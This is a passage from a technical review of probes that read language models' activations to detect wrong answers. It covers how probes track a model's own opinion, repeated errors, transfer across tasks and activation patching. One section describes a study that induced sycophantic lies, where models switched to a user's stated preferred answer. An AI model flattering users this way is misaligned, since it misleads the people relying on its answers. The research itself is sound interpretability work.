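|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
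| Qwen 2.5 7B | Films → mathematics | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Films → mathematics | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Mathematics → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Films → mathematics | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Mathematics → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Films → mathematics | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

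The correctness-only direction tracked the model's opinion in all eight transfers, with every 95% interval above 0.5. In most transfers, it did so about as strongly as the direction built from self-judgement labels. The correctness direction scored below chance in every transfer, and its interval included 0.5 only for OLMo on mathematics.

Balancing endorsed and rejected answers made little difference. For Qwen 2.5 7B tested on films, the correctness direction ranked the wrong but endorsed answer higher in 70% of pairs (a score of 0.300), compared with 72% for the correctness-only direction. So an excess of endorsed answers among the right ones explains little of the reversal. A more likely cause is overlap between the contributions of correctness and endorsement, as in the small example.

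The change of subject does not explain the reversal either. The self-judgement direction scored between 0.649 and 0.915 on held-out questions from the subject it came from, while the correctness direction scored below 0.5 in seven of eight cases. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, where the correctness direction scored 0.693 and the self-judgement direction 0.652.

Despite the low scores, another of Lu's analyses shows that the directions carry information about correctness. Lu regressed the transferred correctness direction's score on o and s, using all four kinds of answer and comparing only answers to the same question. The coefficient for correctness was positive in every transfer, from 0.098 to 0.226, but the coefficient for endorsement was two to four times as large, so endorsement outweighs correctness whenever the two conflict. For Qwen 2.5 7B tested on films, the coefficients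 are 0.173 for correctness and 0.423 for endorsement. Going from a right but rejected answer to a wrong but endorsed one therefore lowers the score by 2 × 0.173 and raises it by 2 × 0.423, for a net rise of 0.50.

Testing only on conflict cases also makes this kind of signal look as bad as possible. The model's verdict is wrong in all of them, so any cue the verdict depends on will be misleading more often than usual. Testing on questions where two models disagree had the same effect on the external probes of Ashuach and colleagues. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 on conflict cases could still help someone find errors in ordinary use, where conflicts are rarer.

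### Controls and limits

For most controls, Lu reports the gap between the self-judgement direction's AUROC for self-judgement and the correctness direction's AUROC for correctness. This gap measures how closely both directions follow self-judgement, so a large gap does not mean that the directions differ. If both were the same direction and predicted self-judgement with an AUROC of 0.75, the gap would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

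The gap held up under several checks. After Lu removed the part of each score that answer length and average token log-probability could predict, the gaps ranged from 0.180 to 0.751. In every transfer, the gap exceeded the range obtained from 100 random directions and from 100 shuffles of the labels. It stayed positive when Lu applied the directions to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. To check whether the directions simply tracked a readiness to reply "Yes", Lu changed the replies to X and Y and tried both assignments of the letters to "correct" and "incorrect". All 16 gaps on these two datasets remained positive, but four are too imprecise to be strong evidence because two models rejected only 13 and 4 correct answers on MMLU.

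None of these controls tests the best linear probe. In the small example, the weights (1, 0) give every right answer a score of 1 and every wrong one −1, so a logistic regression could separate them perfectly, but a difference of means cannot find those weights. Lu notes that the study does not assess predictors adapted to a task. The study shows that a common, simple kind of correctness direction follows the model's opinion, but it does not show that every linear probe does.

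The sample is also unusual because the confidence filter kept only 362 of OLMo's 1,584 eligible pairs of mathematics answers. The gap was positive in 252 of 280 combinations of layer and transfer with the filter and in 228 without it, so the filter strengthens the pattern but does not create it. Some models also rejected surprisingly many of their own right answers. Qwen 2.5 14B confidently rejected 72% of its right answers about films, whereas Gemma rejected only 2% of its right trivia answers. A direction that separates such verdicts may reflect familiarity or a tendency to answer no as much as an evaluation of the answer.

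### Mistakes that the model repeats

Lu's sample leaves out questions that a model got wrong all eight times. Users probably most need a warning on those questions, since asking again would not reveal the mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, with the same meaning, in 15 further samples.

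In the Qwen and Llama series, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues then compared detectors on two matched test sets, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only varying errors, each alongside an equal number of right answers. The ranges cover four models and two datasets of trivia and science questions:

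| Detector | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.457–0.633 | 0.648–0.861 |
| P(True) | 0.529–0.750 | 0.674–0.855 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.363–0.543 | 0.821–0.923 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.747–0.863 | 0.858–0.957 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.693–0.787 | 0.855–0.917 |
| Probe plus a second model, same dataset | 0.812–0.933 | 0.893–0.978 |

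Agreement among samples fails almost by definition, because the test set contains only wrong answers on which the samples agree. The performance of the probe, which has three hidden layers and so is not linear, also dropped in every case.

Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's own activations may not contain enough information to detect self-consistent errors. Their results also support an interpretation more favourable to probes. P(True) is a form of self-judgement, and the probe trained on the same dataset beat it on these errors in all eight comparisons, by 0.066 to 0.219. A probe that detected only the model's opinion should not beat P(True) by this much. However, the right and wrong answers came from different questions, so question difficulty could explain some of the difference.

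A second model helped more reliably. Tan and colleagues gave the question and the first model's answer to another model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the scores:

score = (1 − λ) × own probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose λ on validation data. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.082 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and by 0.050 to 0.100 when they were tested on a different dataset.

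A second model can help detect self-consistent errors because models rarely share them. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. If the first model has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it will rate that answer favourably, but a second model that has learned "Canberra" can still mark it as wrong.

Much of the gain probably comes from the second model's greater knowledge. When Qwen 2.5 72B checked the science answers of Qwen 2.5 7B, the best λ was 1, which ignores the smaller model's activations. Even a 3-billion-parameter model, used alone, reached 0.813 on those answers, compared with 0.825 for the 7-billion-parameter model's own probe. Little of this probe's score on that test therefore needs to come from information specific to the 7-billion-parameter model.

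### False answers that resemble recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why some errors are hard to detect. A model that has often seen the names Barack Obama and Chicago together may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The same association would give the right answer to a question about where his political career began. If activations mainly reflect whether the model has retrieved something it associates with the subject, a probe will not be able to distinguish the wrong answer from the right one.

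To test this, they asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata, a public database. They then stopped later tokens from attending to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if this change was larger than the average for right answers, and an unassociated error otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

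| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The probe's 0.93 on unassociated errors is less impressive given the last row, which shows that views of a person's Wikipedia page predict these errors with an AUROC of 0.87, without any access to the model. Among the least popular people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, 14% were associated errors. A probe trained on a typical mix of errors can therefore score well by detecting obscure people, but it will then miss errors about famous people.

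Training the model to refuse had a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The training therefore did not help it separate associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those errors to only 33%.

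Part of the contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They define an associated error as one in which the model relied on the subject about as much as it does in right answers, or more, so some resemblance in the activations is inevitable. They acknowledge this for their attention analysis and point to separate interventions on the activations, which also affected right answers and associated errors in similar ways.

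Their conclusion that activations reflect recall rather than truth is a little too strong. The probe scored 0.69 on Llama's associated errors (interval 0.66 to 0.72), well above chance, while probability and popularity did no better than chance. Some of that signal might come from the type of question, for example if associated errors are more common for birth dates than for spouses. The rest would be information about correctness that recall alone does not explain.

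### When a probe can correct the model

In other experiments, probes have agreed with the correct answer more often than with the model's wrong one. On the logic problems that Qwen3-4B got wrong, the probe of Villuri and colleagues gave the right verdict 63% of the time and ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.771. These are conflict cases in Lu's sense, except that the model was judging a supplied conclusion and not its own answer.

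The tasks differ in where the mistake arises. In the logic problems, the premises contain everything the model needs to reach the right verdict. If the model computes the right verdict but gives the wrong reply because of a misplaced cut-off, a probe can correct the error. A film question depends on what the model learned in training, and if it learned the wrong actor, its activations may contain nothing that marks the answer as false.

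Confidence probably matters too, because many of Qwen3-4B's errors may have been close calls that a slightly different cut-off would reverse, whereas Lu removed close calls from the sample. The probe for logic problems was also a logistic regression trained on the same task, so it could cancel disturbances that a difference of means cannot. Llama's 0.693 on mathematics is weak evidence that the correctness signal is stronger in calculation than in recall, since the other three models did not show the same pattern.

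In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) first reported a much broader advantage. They took the average difference between right and wrong answers on fifty questions and used it to choose among multiple-choice options. On TruthfulQA, choosing with this direction was right 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the option with the highest log-probability. The direction also did better on general knowledge questions.

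Their October 2026 revision, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reaches a different conclusion. On knowledge benchmarks, the direction mostly tracks the model's own choice of answer and is less accurate than the model's output. TruthfulQA remains an exception, which is plausible because its questions are built around misconceptions, and a model may have learned both the popular answer and the true one. But a direction fitted on TruthfulQA could also reflect how its true answers are worded, for instance if they tend to be more cautious.

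Researchers can check a new probe for this problem by collecting the model's own judgement of every answer and reporting the AUROC on conflict cases separately. If there are too few conflict cases, they can compare right and wrong answers among those the model endorsed. The model's yes-or-no verdict is the same for all of these answers, so it cannot help the probe tell them apart. The strength of the endorsement still can, so the baseline should include the logit margin. On Gemma's trivia answers, this comparison would cover about two thirds of all pairs of right and wrong answers, including all the errors that Gemma would not have flagged itself.

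## Testing the probe on new tasks and new kinds of error

A probe that scores well on held-out questions may still rely on something specific to its dataset, such as the topics or the phrasing. To test this, researchers apply the probe, without retraining it, to data that differ from the training data in a known way.

### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
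| New questions | Other questions from the same trivia set | The probe fitted chance patterns |
| New wording | Typos, a negation, an added instruction | The probe reads phrasing, or the model no longer recognises the fact |
| New subject | From trivia to arithmetic | The probe reads cues specific to the subject |
| New type of error | From results that are one too high to wrong units | The probe recognises particular mistakes |
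| New model | The same procedure on Llama and on Qwen | The finding depends on how one model was built or trained |

It is best to make these changes one at a time. Going from trivia to mathematical word problems changes the subject, question length, number of steps and typical mistake, so a failure could have several causes. Goel and colleagues isolated a single change by leaving out one error type at a time.

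Testing a new model means repeating the whole procedure on it. The old probe's weights can't be reused, because the 500th number in one model's activation is unrelated to the 500th number in another's.

Every transfer score also needs a comparison with the score of a native probe, which is trained on the new task. If the native probe does badly too, there was little signal for the transferred probe to detect. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), an error probe trained on mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions. But native probes reached only 0.63 to 0.69, so even perfect transfer would have raised the AUROC by only about 0.1.

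Datasets for the same task can differ enough that a probe trained on one scores low on another. In *Grounding Probes*, hallucination probes trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluEval scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. Scores were lowest on summaries, even though RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogue.

### A lost ranking or a misplaced cut-off

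Suppose a probe accepts answers that score above 0.5. The table shows its scores for two right and two wrong answers on the original task, and three ways in which it could fail on a new one:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.2 | 1 | 100% |
| Misplaced cut-off | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.25, 0.15 | 1 | 50% |
| Lost ranking | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
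| Reversed ranking | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0 | 0% |

Low accuracy on a new task can come from a misplaced cut-off or a lost ranking, and AUROC can be used to tell which. Moving the cut-off to 0.3 fixes only a misplaced cut-off, much as a new cut-off helped the model that always answered YES. A few labelled examples from the new task are enough to find the new value. If the ranking is reversed, the probe still separates the answers perfectly, but in the opposite direction.

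Misplaced cut-offs are common. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia and applied them to questions about which country a city is in. For Ministral 8B, the AUROC on the city questions was 0.840, but the accuracy with the trivia cut-off was 0.500. The accuracies appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight, since they are also about 0.50 on a task where the models are usually wrong, so the cut-off must have put nearly all the city questions in one class. A probe and cut-off fitted on the city questions reached an accuracy of 0.774, and changing only the trivia probe's cut-off would probably have closed most of the gap.

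This ambiguity affects a result from Kazei, who fitted correctness probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. Kazei measured how far the probes' accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common label. In the Llama model, this margin averaged 18.9 percentage points within a dataset and 15.2 points after transfer. In the Gemma and Qwen models, the transferred probes were less accurate on average than this baseline. This contrast is a good reason not to generalise from one model. But some of the Gemma and Qwen probes may have kept a useful ranking, which accuracy does not measure.

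### From trivia to other facts

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and its weights were the difference of class means. They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer for each model and other TriviaQA questions to fit the probe. They compared it with the model's verbal confidence and with a logistic regression on question embeddings, which are vectors from a separate OpenAI model. The ranges are AUROCs across the six models:

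| Test questions | Trivia probe | Question embeddings | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| One-step arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

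On trivia, the embeddings predicted success better than the probe for five of the six models. On the four new sets other than GSM8K, the probe beat both alternatives in 22 of 24 cases. Testing on trivia alone would therefore have favoured the embeddings, which transfer worse. The probe performed as well when trained on 2,560 trivia questions as on the full training set of 48,540.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence that is absent from the question's meaning. The comparison supports this, but not conclusively, because the two predictors were also fitted differently. A difference of means is less able to fit the peculiarities of trivia than a logistic regression on 3,072 numbers, and that alone could help it transfer to new tasks.

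The probe could also be detecting how famous the subject of a question is. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B gave correctly, those with the highest probe scores included Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Famous names make questions easier in trivia, biography and geography, so a fame signal would transfer well across all three. Good transfer doesn't show what the signal is in other cases either. For example, when Lu applied directions from mathematics to films, they still tracked the model's own opinion.

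The failure on GSM8K more plausibly reflects a boundary between questions whose difficulty is apparent at once and those that need several steps. The paper describes the boundary as one between facts and mathematics, but the same probes did well on one-step arithmetic, where "What is 5 plus 2?" is plainly easier than a product of two three-digit numbers. The GSM8K prompts also showed the models examples with only a final answer, so the models had to solve the problems without writing out their working. They solved between 11% and 44%.

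Success on GSM8K was partly predictable, since probes trained on GSM8K itself were 65% to 67% accurate. Part of the trivia probe's drop in performance on GSM8K came from the choice of layer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.68 at the best layer for GSM8K, although choosing the layer on the test questions inflates the score.

### Detecting an arithmetic error by comparing two readings

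Probes with narrower targets can transfer better. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* gives Gemma 2 2B addition problems with two three-digit numbers and reads the activation at the equals sign, just before the result. It trains one probe to predict the first digit of the model's result and another the first digit of the true sum. The detector reports an error when the two predictions differ.

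If the sum is 327 + 471 and the model is about to write 698, the output probe should give 6 for the hundreds digit and the truth probe 7. The detector compares these two digits, so the model need not have compared them itself.

A probe that rounded a single weighted sum to the nearest digit failed at every layer. Logistic regression with separate weights for each digit predicted the model's digit with about 92% accuracy in the last layers, as did a probe that projects the activation onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle. The digits seem to lie roughly in a circle, so no single direction can put them in order.

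Most versions of the detector were more than 90% accurate on a test set balanced between right and wrong sums. The researchers suggest that the truth probe refines a partial result that the model has computed, rather than adding the numbers itself. Their evidence is that probes could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but could read the true sum only in much later layers. This inference is reasonable, though the probes had only 560 training sums, which may be too few to learn addition even from readable digits.

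Without retraining, the detectors were about 85% accurate on steps from addition-only GSM8K problems in which the model wrote each step as an equation. Detectors trained on such steps were only slightly more accurate. When the model reasoned in ordinary prose, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%. (The detectors used for prose had been trained on sums of numbers with up to five digits.) The loss came mainly from errors in reading the true digit, which the logistic probe got right only 64% of the time, compared with 87% for the model's digit.

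Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms on ordinary sums, because Gemma gets only about 1% of them wrong. In 10,000 sums, a detector that is 95% accurate on both right and wrong results would catch about 99 of 104 errors but also flag about 495 correct results. The researchers tested the detector on a set of GSM8K steps with many more errors, where it flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 12% of the wrong ones.

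### Is there one direction for truth?

Several studies test whether a single direction separates true from false across tasks, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) concludes that each task has its own direction. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) argues that the separation itself weakens when the wording is unfamiliar. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) finds that how well a direction transfers depends on the layer, the task and the instructions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that general and task-specific directions coexist.

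| Study | What the probe judges | Training and test data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | Seven datasets, training on one and testing on another | Most cosines between probes are below 0.5 |
| Haller and colleagues | Supplied statements | The same change of wording in both | AUROC starts at 0.96 or more and falls as the wording becomes less familiar |
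| Poulis and colleagues | Supplied statements | Nine tasks, training on one and testing on another | 0.57 on a counting task where a native probe scores 0.82 |
| Ying and colleagues | Supplied statements and the model's own lies | One domain and then another, or all together | About 0.55 on two kinds of lying, but high scores after joint training |

Much of the disagreement comes from these differences in design.

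In the main experiments of Azizian and colleagues, the activations have 3,584 numbers, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.017. A cosine of 0.4 is more than 20 times that, so "orthogonal" is too strong for many of their pairs of probes. Probes for trivia and other general factual questions also transferred well to each other, and one pair had a cosine above 0.7. Biology and mathematics were the isolated subjects. Across all pairs, the cosine had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer.

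Ying and colleagues found a much better predictor by weighting the cosine with Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The two probes from the earlier example, which each read one of two correlated coordinates, have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a weighted cosine of 0.9. In Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

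That near-perfect fit is partly expected, because the native probes had AUROCs above 0.95. Their scores almost reproduce the labels, so any probe whose scores correlate with theirs must also predict the labels. The measure also requires a native probe, so it cannot replace labelled data from the new task. The fit still supports the earlier warning about ordinary cosines. So does the fact that Ying and colleagues extracted five mutually perpendicular directions that each worked well across all their domains.

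In these studies, probes trained on several tasks did worse on tasks left out of training than on tasks included in it. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. It did much worse than a native probe, and a more complex non-linear probe did no better. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports similarly weak transfer after training on two question sets and testing on a third. Ying and colleagues trained on all their domains and tested on new examples from the same domains, where their results were about as good as those of native probes.

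These results are compatible, because the probe that Azizian and colleagues trained on all seven datasets also came close to the native ones. One direction can serve many tasks if the training data cover them, but neither study shows how to find such a direction for a task missing from the training data, which is the case that matters to someone who deploys a probe. With the usual cut-off, the probes that Azizian and colleagues tested on a left-out dataset accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A much more cautious cut-off reduced the average to 9%, but the probes accepted only 24% of the right answers.

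Ying and colleagues used five types of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. Their failures were on lying, where the label has a different meaning. To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked a model a science or mathematics question, then asked again while claiming expertise and stating a preferred answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a lie even if it was correct. A probe that detected factual correctness perfectly could therefore score poorly.

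The training that turns a base model into a chat model also affects this result. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and, without retraining it, tested it on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was nearly perfect on the plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones. A probe that detects whether the city is in the country mentioned would produce this result, because the negated statements are true when the city is not in that country. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

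Haller and colleagues found that negation made almost no difference to their non-linear probe, but they had retrained it on the negated statements, so it could learn the reversed sign. They were therefore testing whether true and false statements remain separable at all. Poulis and colleagues test whether the original direction still separates them.

The losses that Haller and colleagues found are also more serious because of the retraining. They added typos and stray punctuation to sentences, rearranged them into an unusual word order, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell as perplexity rose, both for the linear probe (slope −0.43) and for P(True), the model's own judgement (slope −0.64). These slopes are useful for comparing methods, but they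 are not drops in AUROC. Translation lowered the AUROC without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording cannot explain every loss. Heavy typos may also destroy the names that a reader needs to judge the statement.

Transfer may depend on how simple the judgement is. Azizian and colleagues found little transfer between mathematics and factual questions, but Poulis and colleagues found nearly perfect transfer from arithmetic to factual statements. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, and 1.0 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. These equations were short and already complete, whereas Azizian and colleagues probed the models' own answers to word problems.

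Probes transferred poorly when the judgement required keeping count. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five. The native probe, trained on the five-city lists, scored 0.82, so the information was available and the transferred probe failed because its direction didn't suit the new task. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for equations with three operations, because even the native probe scored only 0.59 with one of the prompts.

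### Removing cues from the training labels

One way to improve transfer is to prevent the probe from learning cues that work only in the training set. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* adds the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trains the probe to predict whether the added word is right. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" followed by "True" is a positive case and "Canberra" followed by "False" is a negative one. The labels are reversed for "Sydney". Correct and incorrect answers are each equally common in both classes, so an answer's length or style alone cannot predict the label.

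The researchers trained non-linear probes on TriviaQA and tested them on HaluEval and PopQA in three small models. On TriviaQA, probes trained with ordinary right-or-wrong labels did better than probes trained with balanced labels in two of the three models. On the new datasets, the probes trained with balanced labels did better in five of six cases. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the AUROC on HaluEval was 0.745 with balanced labels and 0.654 with ordinary ones. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the difference.

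The balanced design puts linear probes at a disadvantage, because whether the added word fits depends on the word and the answer together. This may partly explain why non-linear probes generally did better in this study. For Qwen 2.5 3B on PopQA, however, a plain difference of means scored higher than the non-linear probe (0.672 against 0.573), even though it had barely beaten chance on the trivia validation questions.

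## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe that works on new tasks may still read something the model never uses. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether its behaviour changes too.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model has answered "Sydney" and the prompt asks it to verify that answer.

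1. Run the model on this prompt and save its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Replace the vectors for "Sydney" with averages over other answers and run the model again. In this corrupted run, the model can't tell which answer it is checking.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one. All later layers then work from the restored activation.
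4. Compare the verdicts.

If restoring the activation brings back the original behaviour, that activation is sufficient for the behaviour, at least while the question and the rest of the prompt are intact.

Ablation starts from an ordinary run and replaces one activation with its average over many prompts, which removes whatever was specific to this prompt. If the behaviour gets worse, the activation was necessary. If nothing changes, the model may not use the activation, or it may hold the same information elsewhere. When two tokens both hold it and later layers can read either, removing one has no effect, even though restoring one brings the behaviour back.

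Steering adds a multiple of some direction v to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength and sign of the push. Patching and ablation usually replace all the numbers in an activation, whereas steering can test the single direction a probe reads. A large push in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers also try random directions of the same length. A null result is hard to interpret because the layer or strength may have been wrong, or later layers may have compensated.

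### Restoring the newline after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues used patching and ablation to test whether Gemma 3 27B uses the activation at the post-answer newline, where their probe predicted the model's verdict almost perfectly. They measured error detection with d′, which comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right answers that the model endorses, and F is the share of wrong answers it endorses. The function z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For Gemma's trivia answers, H is 98% and F is 68%, so d′ = z(H) − z(F) is 2.05 − 0.47, or about 1.6 (the unrounded shares give 1.67). A model that endorsed 79% of its right answers and 21% of its wrong ones would have about the same d′. The measure therefore separates how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones from its general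 tendency to say yes.

This matters here because corrupting the answer lowered both d′ and the average logit margin between Y and N. On the 1,000 questions used for the interventions, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 and the margin fell from 14.2 to −4.2, so Gemma went from favouring yes to favouring no.

The researchers then restored one activation at a time. Recovery is the share of the lost d′ that this restores. For the newline at layer 30, it is (0.89 − 0.09)/(1.17 − 0.09), or 74%.

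| Restored token | Best layer | d′ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 15 | 1.23 | 106% |
| Post-answer newline | 30 | 0.89 | 74% |
| Token after the newline | None | About 0.09 | None |
| Ninth token after the newline | None | About 0.09 | None |
| Last prompt token | 35 | 1.25 | 107% |

A probe could also predict the verdict from the token after the newline, but restoring that token had no effect at any layer, and ablating it had no effect either. This is good evidence that a probe can decode information from a token even when the model makes little use of that information there.

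The order of the best layers suggests that information about the answer moves from the answer tokens to the newline by the middle layers, and then to the last prompt token, where the model produces its verdict.

The newline was sufficient to restore most of the model's error detection, but it was not necessary. Ablating it alone never changed d′ by more than 0.062. Ablating the last answer token alone reduced d′ to −0.21 at layer 22, but had no lasting effect by layer 30, presumably because other tokens had already picked up what they needed. In between, ablating both tokens did more harm than ablating the answer token alone:

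| Ablated token | d′ at layer 27 | d′ at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Last answer token and newline | 0.31 | 0.58 |

Without any ablation, d′ in this experiment was 1.20. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the two tokens hold the signal redundantly. The pattern fits that explanation, but they did not run an important control, which would be to ablate the last answer token together with some other neighbour, such as the token after the newline. Some of the extra harm could therefore come from disturbing any two tokens at once.

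Qwen 2.5 7B behaved similarly. Restoring its newline at layer 15 raised d′ from 0.83 to 1.25, compared with 1.44 in the clean run, and restoring the next token had no effect. Ablating the newline alone changed little. At layer 15, ablating the last answer token alone gave a d′ of 0.93, and ablating both tokens reduced it to 0.45.

### An evaluation, or just the answer?

These results show that the newline can carry information that the model's verdict depends on. Kumaran and colleagues describe that information as an evaluation of the answer, but patching alone can't show that it is one.

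Patching restores all 5,376 numbers in the newline's activation. These may include the identity of the answer, since the newline draws on the answer tokens. Suppose the newline at layer 30 held only the name "Sydney". Restoring it would let later layers compare "Sydney" with the question, which is still intact, and reach the original judgement. Error detection would then recover even though the newline itself contained no judgement. Patching the next token restores nothing, but that doesn't rule this out, because that token may lack a usable copy of the name.

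Patching the whole activation also doesn't test the direction that the probe reads. A more specific test would restore only the probe's score:

h_patched = h_corrupt + [(w·h_clean − w·h_corrupt)/‖w‖²] w

Replacing only the corrupted activation's component along w with the clean one gives it the same probe score as the clean activation and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues did not run this test. If d′ recovered, the direction itself would matter. If d′ did not recover, the difference of class means would be worth trying, because a probe's weights can point far from the direction in which the activations differ.

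The group's earlier paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, answers part of the objection with a swap experiment, in which the researchers replaced the newline's activation with one from a different question. They used 400 cases in which Gemma had stated high confidence and 400 in which it had stated low confidence (the low-confidence cases were drawn with repeats from 221). They gave each case one activation from a high-confidence donor and one from a low-confidence donor, with questions and answers of similar length.

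High-confidence donors raised the stated confidence of low-confidence cases, and low-confidence donors lowered that of high-confidence cases. Both shifts were larger than the change from swaps between cases of similar confidence, and they peaked at layer 26. On multiple-choice questions, and in the reasoning model Magistral Small, the effect was mostly in one direction. The increase from high-confidence donors would be unexpected if the newline carried only the name given as the answer. Suppose Gemma has low confidence in "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and the donor is a question about who wrote *Hamlet*, answered confidently with "Shakespeare". With only the name swapped in, Gemma would be comparing "Shakespeare" with a question about a capital, and its confidence should stay low.

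The swap makes it unlikely that the newline activation carries only the answer's identity, but it does not rule out question difficulty. The activation can also reflect the donor's question, and confident answers tend to come from easy questions, so the swap may have transferred information about how easy the question was instead of how good the answer was. To separate the two, one could take a right and a wrong answer to the same donor question and insert each answer's newline activation into the same unrelated prompt. The donor question's difficulty would then be the same in both cases, and neither answer would fit the new question.

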